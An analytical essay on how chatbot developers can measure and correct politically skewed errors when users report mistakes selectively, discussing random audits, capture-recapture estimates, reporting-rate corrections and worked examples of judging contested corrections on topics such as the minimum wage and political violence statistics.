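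The same problem makes the partisan gaps in fact-checking hard to interpret, since "the population of misinformation is unknown" (*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, 2023). *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) finds that estimates of a chatbot's overall quality based on user ratings can be off by 40 to 50 percentage points. It concludes that no correction will work without some outside knowledge of how people use the feedback buttons.

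A developer can't assume that errors are equally common in both directions. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer questions about 21,727 American news articles, using only the article as evidence. They then had a classifier label each sentence that the article did not support as left- or right-leaning. It labelled 67.5% of these sentences left-leaning overall, and 63.2% when the article came from a right-leaning source. The skew was only slightly smaller in the model with the fewest unsupported sentences, GPT-4o-Mini (66.9%), than in the one with the most (69.8%).

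This is suggestive, but the models were small or are now old, and the classifier was only moderately accurate. Wang and colleagues argue that random classifier mistakes would hide a skew more than create one, but they can't rule out that the classifier judged one side's sentences more accurately than the other's. A sentence can also lean left, or go beyond the article, without being false. The study makes it plausible that current models' errors are unequal, but it doesn't show how unequal they are.

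### Why equal quotas of corrections fail

A developer worried about appearances might accept the same number of corrections in each direction. In the model with 1,500 left-favouring and 500 right-favouring errors, users send true reports of 300 and 100 of them respectively. Accepting every report leaves 1,200 and 400 errors, which is still a ratio of 3:1. Accepting only 100 in each direction leaves 1,400 and 400, so the developer knowingly leaves 200 errors unfixed and the ratio rises to 3.5:1. The developer could instead accept 300 in each direction by approving 200 mistaken complaints that correct answers favour the right. That would create 200 new left-favouring errors, so the totals would again be 1,400 and 400.

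The quota preserves balance if the model really started with 1,000 errors of each kind. It leaves 900 of each, compared with 700 left-favouring and 900 right-favouring errors without it. But it does this only by keeping 200 known left-favouring errors, and it doesn't help people misled by right-favouring ones. In the version with new errors, where the numbers settle at 333 and 1,000, the developer already accepts 100 corrections from each side, so the quota would change nothing.

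Account suspensions on social media are a real example of the same mistake. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020. By the following July, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who had used a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who had used a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump group had also shared four times as many links to news sites rated low-quality, whether the raters were professional fact-checkers or politically balanced groups of ordinary people. The study shows that a neutral rule could produce unequal suspensions, which Twitter could have equalised only by treating similar behaviour differently. It doesn't rule out bias at Twitter.

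Equalising the effort spent looking for errors is a better idea. FactCheck.org's *Our Process* says that the organisation tries to spend equal time reviewing claims by Republicans and Democrats, looks at both in the same venues and holds them to the same standards, but it doesn't promise to find equal numbers of false claims. A chatbot developer can do the equivalent by looking harder for the errors that users under-report, while still fixing every error they do report.

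### The comparison with predictive policing

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known mathematical result on this kind of skew, which concerns software that tells police where to patrol. The paper models a single officer who covers two neighbourhoods. Each day the officer draws a ball from an urn, red for one neighbourhood and black for the other, and patrols the matching neighbourhood. The officer then puts the ball back and, if the patrol found a crime, adds another of the same colour. The mix of colours therefore records the crimes found and sets the odds of where the officer goes next.

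Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the model sends the officer only to the neighbourhood with 11%. If the rates are equal, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on how many balls of each colour were in the urn at the start. Adding crimes that residents report themselves weakens the runaway effect but doesn't remove it.

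Error reports, like these crime records, reflect both how much there is to find and how hard people look, without separating the two. The main difference is that in the urn, each discovery makes another patrol to the same place more likely, whereas in the chatbot example, users decide what to report and each correction removes an error from the model. The more heavily reported kind of error therefore becomes scarce, and reports of it fall. That is why the chatbot's gap peaks or settles, while the officer ends up in one neighbourhood. A developer could still create a runaway loop if it sent its own fact-checkers mainly to the topics with the most complaints, where they would find more errors.

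The remedy for the urn doesn't transfer well either. Ensign and colleagues give less weight to crimes discovered in places that police visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the software discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there. A police department knows where it sent its officers, but a developer doesn't know its users' reporting rates. Discarding a true correction also leaves a wrong answer in the model, whereas discarding a crime record only changes an estimate.

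Crime reports from victims are a closer match. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey in which 13% to 33% of victims, depending on the district, had gone to the police. Usaquén had the highest share of victims of any district and the lowest reporting rate. Software trained on the reported crimes predicted 20.4% of the true number of hot spots there, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported.

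Akpinar and colleagues then divided each district's predicted crime by its known reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but often put them in the wrong places. Similarly, a developer that somehow learned its two reporting rates could estimate how many right-favouring errors it was missing, but not which answers contained them.

Later work complicates the evidence from policing. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated both predictive software and the older practice of sending officers to known hot spots in Baltimore, and found feedback loops in both. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the reverse of what earlier studies of other cities had found. It also cites a 2018 field trial that found no significant racial difference in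 arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did, although the trial did not test the effects of long use. The mathematics shows that skew can build up, but its direction and size depend on local data.

### Which assumptions matter

The exact numbers in the chatbot example don't matter much, but the conclusion depends on the two reporting rates staying different. That difference might not last. But Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. If users keep sorting themselves this way, each company will hear less and less from one side, and the gap between its reporting rates could widen.

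The example also assumes that each correction changes one answer and nothing else. Törnberg and colleagues tested something close to this by training two copies of the same model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The two copies gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of survey questions not seen in training, depending on the model family. Copies of one model, Qwen, diverged even on subjects that the researchers had left out of the training. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looks inside models for a mechanism that spreads political stance across topics, and separates neurons tied to a single political topic from neurons involved in political stance generally.

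The experiment by Törnberg and colleagues used opinions as feedback and a deliberately extreme 90/10 split, so factual corrections may well spread less. But even a little spillover would add to the skew. If every ten corrections that help one side also created one new error in that side's favour, the invented model would have 363 left-favouring and 788 right-favouring errors after three cycles, compared with 343 and 729 without spillover.

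Another simplification is that all errors of one kind are equally likely to be reported. Some right-favouring errors may concern things no user ever checks, and those would stay in the model forever, even if no new errors arose. But people presumably report the errors they run into most often, so the remaining errors probably mislead fewer people than you would expect from their number.

The assumption that both kinds of error start out equally common matters most for deciding whether selective reporting does harm. If the model begins with 1,500 left-favouring errors and 500 right-favouring ones, and users report 30% and 10% as before, the unequal reporting brings it closer to balance for a while. After four cycles, 360 left-favouring and 328 right-favouring errors remain. After five, the counts are 252 and 295, and the lean has reversed. During that fifth cycle, the developer still receives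 more than three times as many reports of left-favouring errors (108) as of right-favouring ones (33).

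## Finding the errors that nobody reports

In the last of those invented models, the developer could notice that the lean had reversed only by checking answers nobody had complained about, or by getting more information from the complaints it already had.

### Random audits

In a random audit, people check a random sample of answers, whether or not anyone complained about them. OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations can't substitute for such an audit.

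Suppose left-favouring errors appear in 2% of a chatbot's answers on contested topics, and right-favouring errors in another 2%. Checkers reviewing 5,000 randomly chosen answers should find about 100 of each kind, give or take 19 (a 95% margin). This assumes the answers are to different questions. If one popular question came up hundreds of times in the sample, a single error repeated in those answers could make up most of the count.

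The sample size depends on how small a skew the developer wants to detect. If the two kinds of error appear in shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of answers, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers. Telling 2% from 2.5% takes about 14,000, and an audit of 5,000 would miss that difference more often than not. Large skews are much cheaper to find. In the version of the main example where new errors keep arriving, the totals settle at 333 left-favouring and 1,000 right-favouring errors. If the second figure amounts to 2% of answers, an audit of about 1,200 would be enough.

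A small sample may tell a developer more than millions of user ratings. Harvard (2021) describes an official who asked statisticians to choose between a well-understood sample of 5% and a larger data set with unknown biases. They chose the 5% sample, even when the official asked about a data set covering 90%.

Checkers can still misjudge answers in a random sample. Of the 5,000 answers, about 4,800 contain neither kind of error. If checkers wrongly marked 1% of those as right-favouring errors and never made the opposite mistake, they would count 148 right-favouring errors and 100 left-favouring ones, even though the model had made 100 of each. This is a real risk because the professional fact-checkers in the study of Grok and Perplexity agreed only 64% of the time. Checkers should at least not know whether anyone complained about an answer, and the team should include people who disagree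 politically.

Human checking is expensive, so a developer might have a model score every answer first. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested ways of using such scores on data that people had already labelled. They recommend sorting the answers into bands by score, sampling each band in proportion to its size, and basing the result on the human judgements. Adding the best simple score-based correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Sampling some bands more heavily than others sometimes helped, but it could also make the result less accurate when the model was confident about answers on which human judgements varied. That seems a serious danger with political claims, because a scoring model that shares the chatbot's misconceptions would confidently rate them as correct.

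Another option is to combine a few human labels with many from a model, allowing for how often the model misses errors and raises false alarms, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. For politically contested claims, the developer would have to measure both rates separately for left-favouring and right-favouring errors. When errors are very rare, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that uniform random sampling requires too many answers. It proposes learning where failures cluster, sampling more heavily there, and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. But its evidence comes from school maths problems, where nobody disputes the right answer.

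### Repeat reports

Repeat reports take less work to collect, because the developer already has them. When several people report the same fallen tree, the first report shows that the problem exists, and the pace of later ones shows how readily people report such problems. In their study of city complaint lines, Liu and colleagues counted repeat reports from just after the first one until the city inspected or fixed the problem, or a time limit ran out. In its simplest form, their estimate of the reporting rate is the total number of repeat reports divided by the total time spent counting.

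They applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. The average inspected problem had received 1.41 reports. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical problem with roots or pavements, the delay was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Reporting rates were higher where more residents were white, had degrees or earned more. Chicago also had large differences between areas, but some of the demographic patterns differed.

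Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York in August 2020, provided a good test because the researchers knew roughly when the trees had fallen and could compare real reporting delays with predicted ones. The correlation was 0.88 when they averaged the incidents within 30 groups, but only 0.20 for individual incidents. The method is therefore good at comparing kinds of problem but poor at predicting when someone will report a particular tree.

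In the chatbot example, repeat reports would distinguish the two models that looked identical from first reports alone. Suppose each error stays in the model for one full cycle after its first report. If users have a 30% chance of reporting an error at least once in a cycle, they file an average of 0.36 reports about it per cycle. For a 10% chance, the average is 0.11. The 300 known left-favouring errors would then draw about 107 repeat reports, and the 100 known right-favouring ones about 11. If the model instead had 1,500 left-favouring and 500 right-favouring errors, and users reported 20% of each, there would be about 67 and 22 repeat reports.

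This works only if people report independently. Liu and colleagues warn that their method doesn't easily handle private problems, such as bedbugs in a flat, where the people who might complain probably talk to each other. Chatbot conversations are private too, but thousands of users can run into the same error separately. Their reports are no longer independent when a screenshot of an error spreads on social media and hundreds of people report it because they saw the post. One person can also complain repeatedly. New York's parks department gave the researchers scrambled caller identifiers so that they could remove such repeats, and a developer could use similar identifiers without keeping names.

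Known errors also tend to be the ones that many users run into, so repeat reports of them probably overstate the reporting rate for errors in general. The developer would then underestimate how many errors it was missing. A developer that fixes errors within hours will collect few repeat reports, and it would be wrong to leave known errors in place to collect more. But it could copy the storm test. If a court strikes down a law, for example, the developer knows when the chatbot's old answer became wrong and can measure how long the first complaint takes to arrive.

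### Capture and recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking what share of a second catch carries the mark. A developer can treat two channels for finding errors as two catches. Suppose user reports uncover 270 left-favouring errors and an outside research team finds 200, of which 54 are also on the users' list. Users therefore caught 27% of the errors that the team found. If they caught 27% of all left-favouring errors, the total is

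$$\frac{270 \times 200}{54} = 1{,}000$$

with a 95% range of roughly 800 to 1,200. The two channels together have found 416 errors, so nearly 600 are still unknown.

If users and the research team both find mostly conspicuous errors, the estimate will be too low. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 errors are conspicuous and 500 are obscure. Users report 49% of the conspicuous ones and 5% of the obscure ones, while the research team finds 36% and 4%. The lists are as long as before, at 270 and 200, but now share about 89 errors, so the estimate falls to about 600.

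The developer cannot tell from the result that this has happened. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log, on a test system that also kept a complete count. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state, which the outages did not affect, raised this to 269. (Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing faults.) In a separate simulation, losing a fifth more of the actions that the final-state record couldn't show reduced the share of intervals containing the true number to 19% but barely widened the intervals.

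Reviewers also have to decide which reports concern the same error. "No job losses" and "hardly any job losses" could count as one error or two. If reviewers failed to recognise 14 of the 54 matches, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,350. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that software engineers have long used capture and recapture to estimate how many defects an inspection missed. It also describes the same matching problem in ecology, where a laboratory mistake in identifying an animal from its DNA can create a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again, which inflates the estimate.

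A third channel helps show whether the other two tend to find the same errors. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources for this reason.

A random audit is an even better choice for one of the channels, because a random sample doesn't depend on what users notice. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity*, propose this for places such as retirement homes, where people with symptoms are more likely to volunteer for testing. Staff test volunteers first, then test a random sample from the full list of residents. This design works however unrepresentative the volunteers are, as *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) also points out.

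For the chatbot, the equivalent of the residents' list could be 50,000 questions on contested topics, of which the model gets 1,000 wrong in each direction. Users report 300 left-favouring and 100 right-favouring errors. The developer then audits a random tenth of the questions and finds 100 errors of each kind. Users had already reported 30 of the left-favouring ones and 10 of the right-favouring ones, so 70 and 90 are new. Dividing the new ones by the share of questions audited and adding the reported ones gives the totals:

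$$300 + \frac{70}{0.1} = 1{,}000 \qquad\qquad 100 + \frac{90}{0.1} = 1{,}000$$

The margins are 156 for left-favouring errors and 176 for right-favouring ones, compared with 184 for the audit alone, so the reports add only a little precision. Lyles and colleagues found much larger gains in simulations, but their volunteers accounted for more than half of all cases. Their basic method also assumes a test that is never wrong, and nobody has such a test for contested claims.

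Audits can also make the reports more useful for deciding where to look. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York complaints with about a million city inspections, excluding inspections that complaints had triggered. Predictions from the combined data correlated 5.3 times as strongly with real inspection results as predictions from complaints alone. A developer could use small audits to learn which topics have many errors but few reports, and send its fact-checkers there.

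### Why weighting can't replace missing facts

If a developer knows what share of each kind of error users report, it can weight each accurate report by the inverse of that share. If users report 30% of left-favouring errors and 10% of right-favouring ones, each accurate report counts as about 3.3 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. The 300 reports of left-favouring errors and the 100 reports of right-favouring ones then each represent an estimated 1,000 errors.

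The weights have to reflect whatever makes people report. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* tested this on simulated ratings of answers, 62.5% of which were good. When only the topic affected how often users gave feedback, weighting each topic by the inverse of its response rate produced an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of the true share. When dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to respond, the same method was off by about 25 points. A more elaborate method that started with a rough estimate of how much more often dissatisfied users respond was off by 8 points, although its 95% range ran from 38% to 72%. A developer that weighted political reports by topic alone would make the same mistake as the simpler method, because whether selective reporters report an error depends on which side it hurts.

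However well the developer weights the reported corrections, they can't teach the model facts that nobody reported. If the developer gives corrections of right-favouring errors ten times the usual weight in fine-tuning, the model learns the same 100 facts more strongly and still gets the other 900 wrong. Any mistaken correction that reviewers let through also gets ten times the weight.

Adjusting for uneven feedback is more useful when the aim is to teach a general preference. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on signals such as whether a user copied an answer. Users often copy good factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, even if they enjoy it. The method therefore estimates both how likely users are to act on a response and how likely they are to approve of it, so that silence doesn't automatically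 count as disapproval. A reward model can apply what it learns from one helpful answer to similar answers, but giving more weight to the correction of a jobs forecast won't supply the correct poverty forecast.

### Looking for the missing errors

In a mirrored search, reviewers who accept a correction also look for a counterpart error that hurts the other side. In the minimum-wage case, the reviewer who corrects the jobs figure would also check what the chatbot says about poverty against the same forecast. If the chatbot had misstated one senator's voting record, the reviewer could ask it the same question about a senator from the other party.

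At first, this directs the extra effort to the errors that users overlook. Suppose one search in five finds an error that nobody reported. In the first cycle, correcting 300 left-favouring errors leads reviewers to 60 unreported right-favouring ones, and correcting 100 right-favouring errors leads them to 20 unreported left-favouring ones. That leaves 680 left-favouring and 840 right-favouring errors, a gap of 160 instead of 200.

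The benefit is limited if new errors keep arriving. With 100 new errors of each kind per cycle, users eventually report equal numbers in both directions, so reviewers also split their searches equally. The totals of uncorrected errors settle at about 278 and 833, which are both lower than without the searches but still in a 3:1 ratio. The success rate of one in five is also a guess, which a developer would have to replace with its own figure. Reviewers must also be free to find nothing, because requiring every correction to be matched by one in the other direction would impose a quota.

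Raising the lower reporting rate would do more. If users reported 20% of right-favouring errors instead of 10%, these errors would settle at 500 even without mirrored searches, compared with 333 left-favouring ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that cities advertise their complaint lines or send inspectors to areas that report little, but caution that people's habits may be hard to change. A developer could invite organisations with opposing views to review answers in their field, or ask randomly chosen users whether anything in an answer looks wrong. Neither requires guessing anyone's politics. Many users would still ignore the request, as nearly a third of participants did in the headline experiment by Martel and colleagues.

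Since several of these methods can fail without anyone noticing, a developer should decide in advance what would make it distrust each one.

| Method | Main cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | About 1,700 hours for 5,000 answers, at an assumed 20 minutes each | Two teams find different skews in the same answers |
| Repeat reports | Matching reports of the same error | A few widely shared errors supply most of the repeats |
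| Capture and recapture | A second channel, plus matching | Adding a third channel changes the total sharply |
| Inverse weighting | Little, once the developer knows the rates | Weighted totals disagree with the next audit |
| Mirrored search | One extra search per accepted correction | Reviewers find a counterpart almost always, or almost never |
| Inviting reports | Outreach, and more reports to judge | Reports increase but reveal few new errors |

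### Coding the correction instead of the user

To use these methods, the developer has to record which side each error or correction favours. Coders can judge this from the question, the chatbot's answer and the proposed correction. They shouldn't see who sent the correction or whether reviewers accepted it, since either could sway them. The corrected jobs figure helps opponents of a higher minimum wage, even if a trade unionist sent it in. Two coders with different politics should work separately, with options for "neither side" and "unclear".

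The alternative, inferring each user's politics and counting reports from the left and from the right, measures the wrong thing because people sometimes correct errors that help their own side. In the Community Notes pilot, about one in six of the checked flags were corrections of this kind.

Guessing users' politics would also be inaccurate. Even with lists of whom people followed on X, the study of note requests could score fewer than half of the authors. A chatbot developer would usually have to guess from conversations, and a user who asks for the best arguments against a minimum wage might be an opponent, or a supporter preparing for a debate. Wrong guesses make skewed reports look more balanced. If conservatives sent 300 reports and liberals sent 100, a developer who guessed each person's politics correctly 80% of the time would count 260 and 140, so a 3:1 ratio would look like less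 than 2:1. Coders make mistakes about corrections too, but a colleague can check their work by rereading the text, while checking a guess about someone's politics requires asking them.

Inferring users' politics also threatens their privacy. European Union law gives political opinions special protection as personal data, and a leaked list of users' presumed politics could harm the people on it. Companies such as Anthropic and Google separate feedback from accounts, and profiling the senders would undermine that separation. People who suspected that a company was keeping such a list might stop reporting errors, most likely those who already trusted it least.

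Coding by content doesn't always give a clear answer. A corrected date may help no party, and a correction about tariffs could help different parties in different countries or decades. Coders should record the country and date along with the direction, and mark the direction "unclear" when they would otherwise be guessing.

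## Deciding whether a contested correction is right

A correction may be right or wrong regardless of which side it would help. No large developer publishes its procedure for judging corrections to contested claims, but research on human fact-checking suggests a workable one. A reviewer would reproduce the answer, merge duplicate reports, remove the sender's identity and rhetoric, and classify the dispute before choosing an outcome.

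### Reproducing the answer

The reviewer starts by repeating the question to check whether the error is consistent or a chance slip. The reviewer should use a fresh account with memory turned off, because chatbots increasingly tailor answers to saved information about the user.

Researchers at Princeton University measured this effect on 160 American ChatGPT users in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension submitted the same questions to ChatGPT through each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory. The researchers subtracted the ordinary variation between repeated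 answers from the difference between the two settings.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The average shift was small, but individual answers can move much further. With memory off, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0, but with memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such an endorsement, both with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

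These results are preliminary, and the AI judges rated slant, not accuracy, so nobody knows how often personalisation produces a false statement. But a reviewer who can't reproduce an error shouldn't assume that the user invented it. If the user's saved conversation is available, the reviewer can rerun the question with it as context. If the error appears only with that context, the way the chatbot uses context needs to change, and teaching the model the right figure again would achieve little.

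### Merging reports and removing the sender

The reviewer next merges all reports of the same error into one case. The number of reports helps the reviewer estimate reporting rates and decide which cases are urgent, but it isn't evidence that the answer is wrong. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Community Note that refuted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned a "helpful" rating within about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its "helpful" status.

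Someone who won't rule on the case should then rewrite the report as a neutral statement. "As a small-business owner I'm sick of your lies about the minimum wage" becomes "According to the answer, the office forecast no job losses, but page 3 of the forecast gives a figure for them." This version keeps the evidence and drops the sender's name, occupation, politics and tone. Community Notes contributors tend to mark down notes by people from the other party, and reviewers at an AI company could easily do the same. Removing credentials loses useful information when the sender is a real expert, but an expert can usually point to a document, which stays in the file.

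### Six kinds of dispute

The minimum-wage forecast could lead to six kinds of dispute, which need different treatment. Reviewers make mistakes when they treat every complaint as a question of true or false.

| Kind of dispute | Example | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Did the office forecast any job losses? | Correct the answer |
| Outdated fact | The office has published a newer forecast | Correct it and give the date |
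| Contested estimate | Economists expect different numbers of lost jobs | Add uncertainty, with a range |
| Definition | Does a cut in hours count as a lost job? | Attribute the figure and state the definition |
| Framing or omission | The answer gives the jobs figure but leaves out poverty | Add the missing fact if readers would be misled without it |
| Value | Is less poverty worth some lost jobs? | Leave alone, or attribute the competing views |

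The four possible outcomes are to correct the answer, attribute a claim to whoever makes it, add uncertainty, or leave the answer alone. A report can call for more than one, since people often attach a demand about values to a valid factual correction.

Omissions are the hardest to judge, because every answer leaves out almost everything. One test is whether the omission would leave a reader who asked this question with a false belief. Another is whether the reviewer would accept the same complaint if it helped the other side. A reviewer is applying two standards if they would add the poverty figure to an answer about jobs but wouldn't add the jobs figure to an answer about poverty.

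If a chatbot hedges on every disputed claim, campaigners can make a well-established fact look doubtful just by complaining about it. The reviewer should therefore ask for a range only when credible estimates differ.

### Four reports

The original minimum-wage report is easy to decide. The correction would help the political right, the wrong answer appears in nearly every wording of the question, and the jobs figure is on the page the user cited. The reviewer corrects it as a plain fact. A mirrored search then turns up the mistake about poverty, which the reviewer also corrects as a plain fact.

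Suppose a supporter of the increase objects to the corrected answer and cites an academic study that found no job losses. The change they want would help the left. If the question was what the office forecast, the answer is right and the reviewer should leave it alone. If the question was what a higher minimum wage would do, the chatbot has presented one contested estimate as settled. The reviewer should then add the range of credible estimates, including both the study and the forecast, because replacing the forecast with the study would repeat the mistake in the other direction.

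In another invented case, a user asks how many antisemitic hate crimes there were in the United States in 2025, and the chatbot answers 6,274. The user reports that campus protests against Israel inflate this number and asks the chatbot to remove it, which would mostly help the left. The figure comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a Jewish advocacy group, and covers assault, harassment and vandalism, according to The Algemeiner's *ADL Reports Overall Drop in US Antisemitic Incidents, Rise in Assaults*. Axios' *Assaults against U.S. Jews reach 46-year high* (2026) adds that the tally goes beyond hate crimes to include verbal harassment and campus speeches. Critics have objected that the ADL counts protests over Gaza, while the ADL says it counts only some of them.

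The user is therefore right that 6,274 is not a count of hate crimes, but the reviewer should keep the figure, relabel it as "incidents", attribute it to the ADL and say what it covers. The answer should also include the fall in the total from the year before and the rise in assaults from 196 to 203, since either fact could mislead without the other. Early FBI data point to a fall in anti-Jewish hate crimes, though Axios reports that this could change as more police departments submit their figures.

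### Counting political violence

The fourth report would help the political right. When asked which side commits more political violence in America, a chatbot answers that right-wing extremists do. A user replies that left-wing attacks outnumbered right-wing ones in 2025 and cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a security think tank.

CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* (2025) does contain this finding for the period up to 4 July, but it also contains figures that support the chatbot. *In blaming left for political violence, JD Vance ignores long-term trends* (Sherman, 2025) presents it alongside a count by the libertarian Cato Institute.

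| Count | Left-wing | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS: attacks and plots, January to 4 July 2025 | 5 | 1 |
| CSIS: attacks and plots per year, earlier average | 4 (2016–2024) | 20 (2011–2024) |
| CSIS: people killed, past decade | 13 | 112 |
| Cato: share of people killed, 1975 to September 2025 | about 2% | 11% |

Most of the remaining deaths in Cato's count were the work of Islamist attackers, whom a question about left and right leaves out altogether.

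The counts also depend on what researchers include. CSIS, a think tank, defines terrorism as premeditated violence, or the threat of it, meant to achieve political goals through broad psychological impact. Yousef (2025) reports in *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* that CSIS left out arson attacks on Tesla cars and chargers because the attackers did not seem to be trying to kill anyone. It did count the burning of 11 New York police cars, which the terrorism researcher Jacob Ware might have left out.

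The coding of a single case can change the totals. In May 2025 a gunman killed two Israeli embassy staff in Washington. CSIS coded the motive as ethnonationalist, while Cato coded the attacker as left-wing. If CSIS had followed Cato, its left-wing count for the half-year would have risen from five to six. Deaths attributed to the left would have risen from zero to two, equal to the number attributed to the right.

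Researchers don't even agree on the totals for 2025. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 39 attacks and 50 deaths, while CSIS later counted 40 attacks and 31 deaths, according to WaterISAC's *Center for Strategic and International Studies*. ISD codes narrower motives, such as white supremacy or militant anarchism, instead of sorting attacks into left and right. Some coding choices have no factual answer. Lawfare points out that when mental illness has shaped an attack, coders must decide whether to go by the attacker's stated aim or by how credible that aim is.

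The numbers for early 2025 are also very small. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, accuse the CSIS brief of fatal analytic flaws, and Cooter told Yousef that five cases were too few to support a claim of a major increase. A rough calculation supports her. If left-wing and right-wing incidents were equally common, six incidents would split at least as unevenly as five to one about 22% of the time. The fall in right-wing incidents is much harder to explain by chance. At the earlier average, there would have been about ten in half a year. If incidents were independent, one or none would occur in only about one of every 2,000 half-years. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote the brief, also considers the fall the more striking result.

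Some conservatives would object that the comparison is rigged. City Journal argues that the usual statistics come from advocacy groups and omit riots, as well as attacks on Tesla dealerships and immigration enforcement facilities. The Tesla point is a fair criticism of CSIS's count, and an answer about "political violence" should make clear whether its figures cover only terrorism. But CSIS did include the July 2025 attack on an immigration detention centre in Texas, and neither CSIS nor Cato fits the description of an advocacy group with a reason to protect the left.

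The reviewer should attribute the figures and keep the broader conclusion. A good answer would say that right-wing attackers have killed far more people than left-wing ones over the past few decades and, in CSIS's data, carried out more attacks in every full year since 1994. It would add that CSIS counted more left-wing incidents in the first half of 2025, based on six cases, and that researchers disagree about what to include. Answering "It depends on your definition" would be too weak, because the long-run result holds in both data sets. The claim that "the left is more violent" would overstate the evidence, and Sherman, writing for the fact-checker PolitiFact, rated a similar claim by Vice President JD Vance "Mostly False".

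### Professional fact-checkers

Fact-checkers are an obvious choice to make such rulings, but how well they agree seems to depend on the material. Chuai and colleagues cite research that found high agreement between fact-checkers from different organisations, whereas the fact-checkers in the study of Grok and Perplexity often disagreed. This is probably because fact-checking organisations choose claims they can settle, while the posts users ask about are often vague. User reports to a chatbot are probably more like those posts. A developer could have two fact-checkers work on each case separately and treat disagreement as a sign that someone has misclassified it. If two trained people read a claim classified as plain fact differently, it may really be an estimate or a definition.

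Fact-checkers' choice of claims matters if a developer uses published fact-checks to decide which corrections are right. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* analyses 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. The false statements were 88.1% more likely than the true ones to mention Democratic politicians and 26.5% less likely to mention Republican ones. False statements that mentioned politicians were also more likely to favour Republicans. As with user reports, the data can't show whether there were more falsehoods about Democrats or whether fact-checkers looked harder for them.

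The fact-checkers' archive would help a developer more with false attacks on Democrats than with false attacks on Republicans. The coverage would be uneven even if every verdict were right. A developer would do better to hire fact-checkers to rule on its own cases, including those from random audits, than to correct only what they have already written about.

### Politically balanced panels

Ordinary people can do some of this work. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. Chuai and colleagues are slightly more cautious, saying that such crowds can approach the professionals' accuracy.

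Averaging ratings reduces error because individual mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose people rate an answer's accuracy from 1 to 7 and the right score is 4. Democrats rate it 1 point too high on average, Republicans 1 point too low, and individuals vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 1.5. Ten Democrats and ten Republicans will average about 4, with a typical error of $1.5/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.34 points. Fifteen Democrats and five Republicans will average about 4.5, and recruiting thousands more people in the same proportion won't bring the average closer to 4.

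Balancing a panel removes only biases that are equal and opposite. If the Republicans were 2 points too low, the balanced panel would average 3.5. If both groups believed the same myth, the panel would confidently endorse it.

A panel is probably most useful for disputes over framing. Its members are ordinary readers, so their reactions are direct evidence of whether an omission would mislead ordinary readers. They have no such advantage in interpreting a budget table. The developer should assign the cases, because volunteers who choose their own mostly pick the other side's errors.

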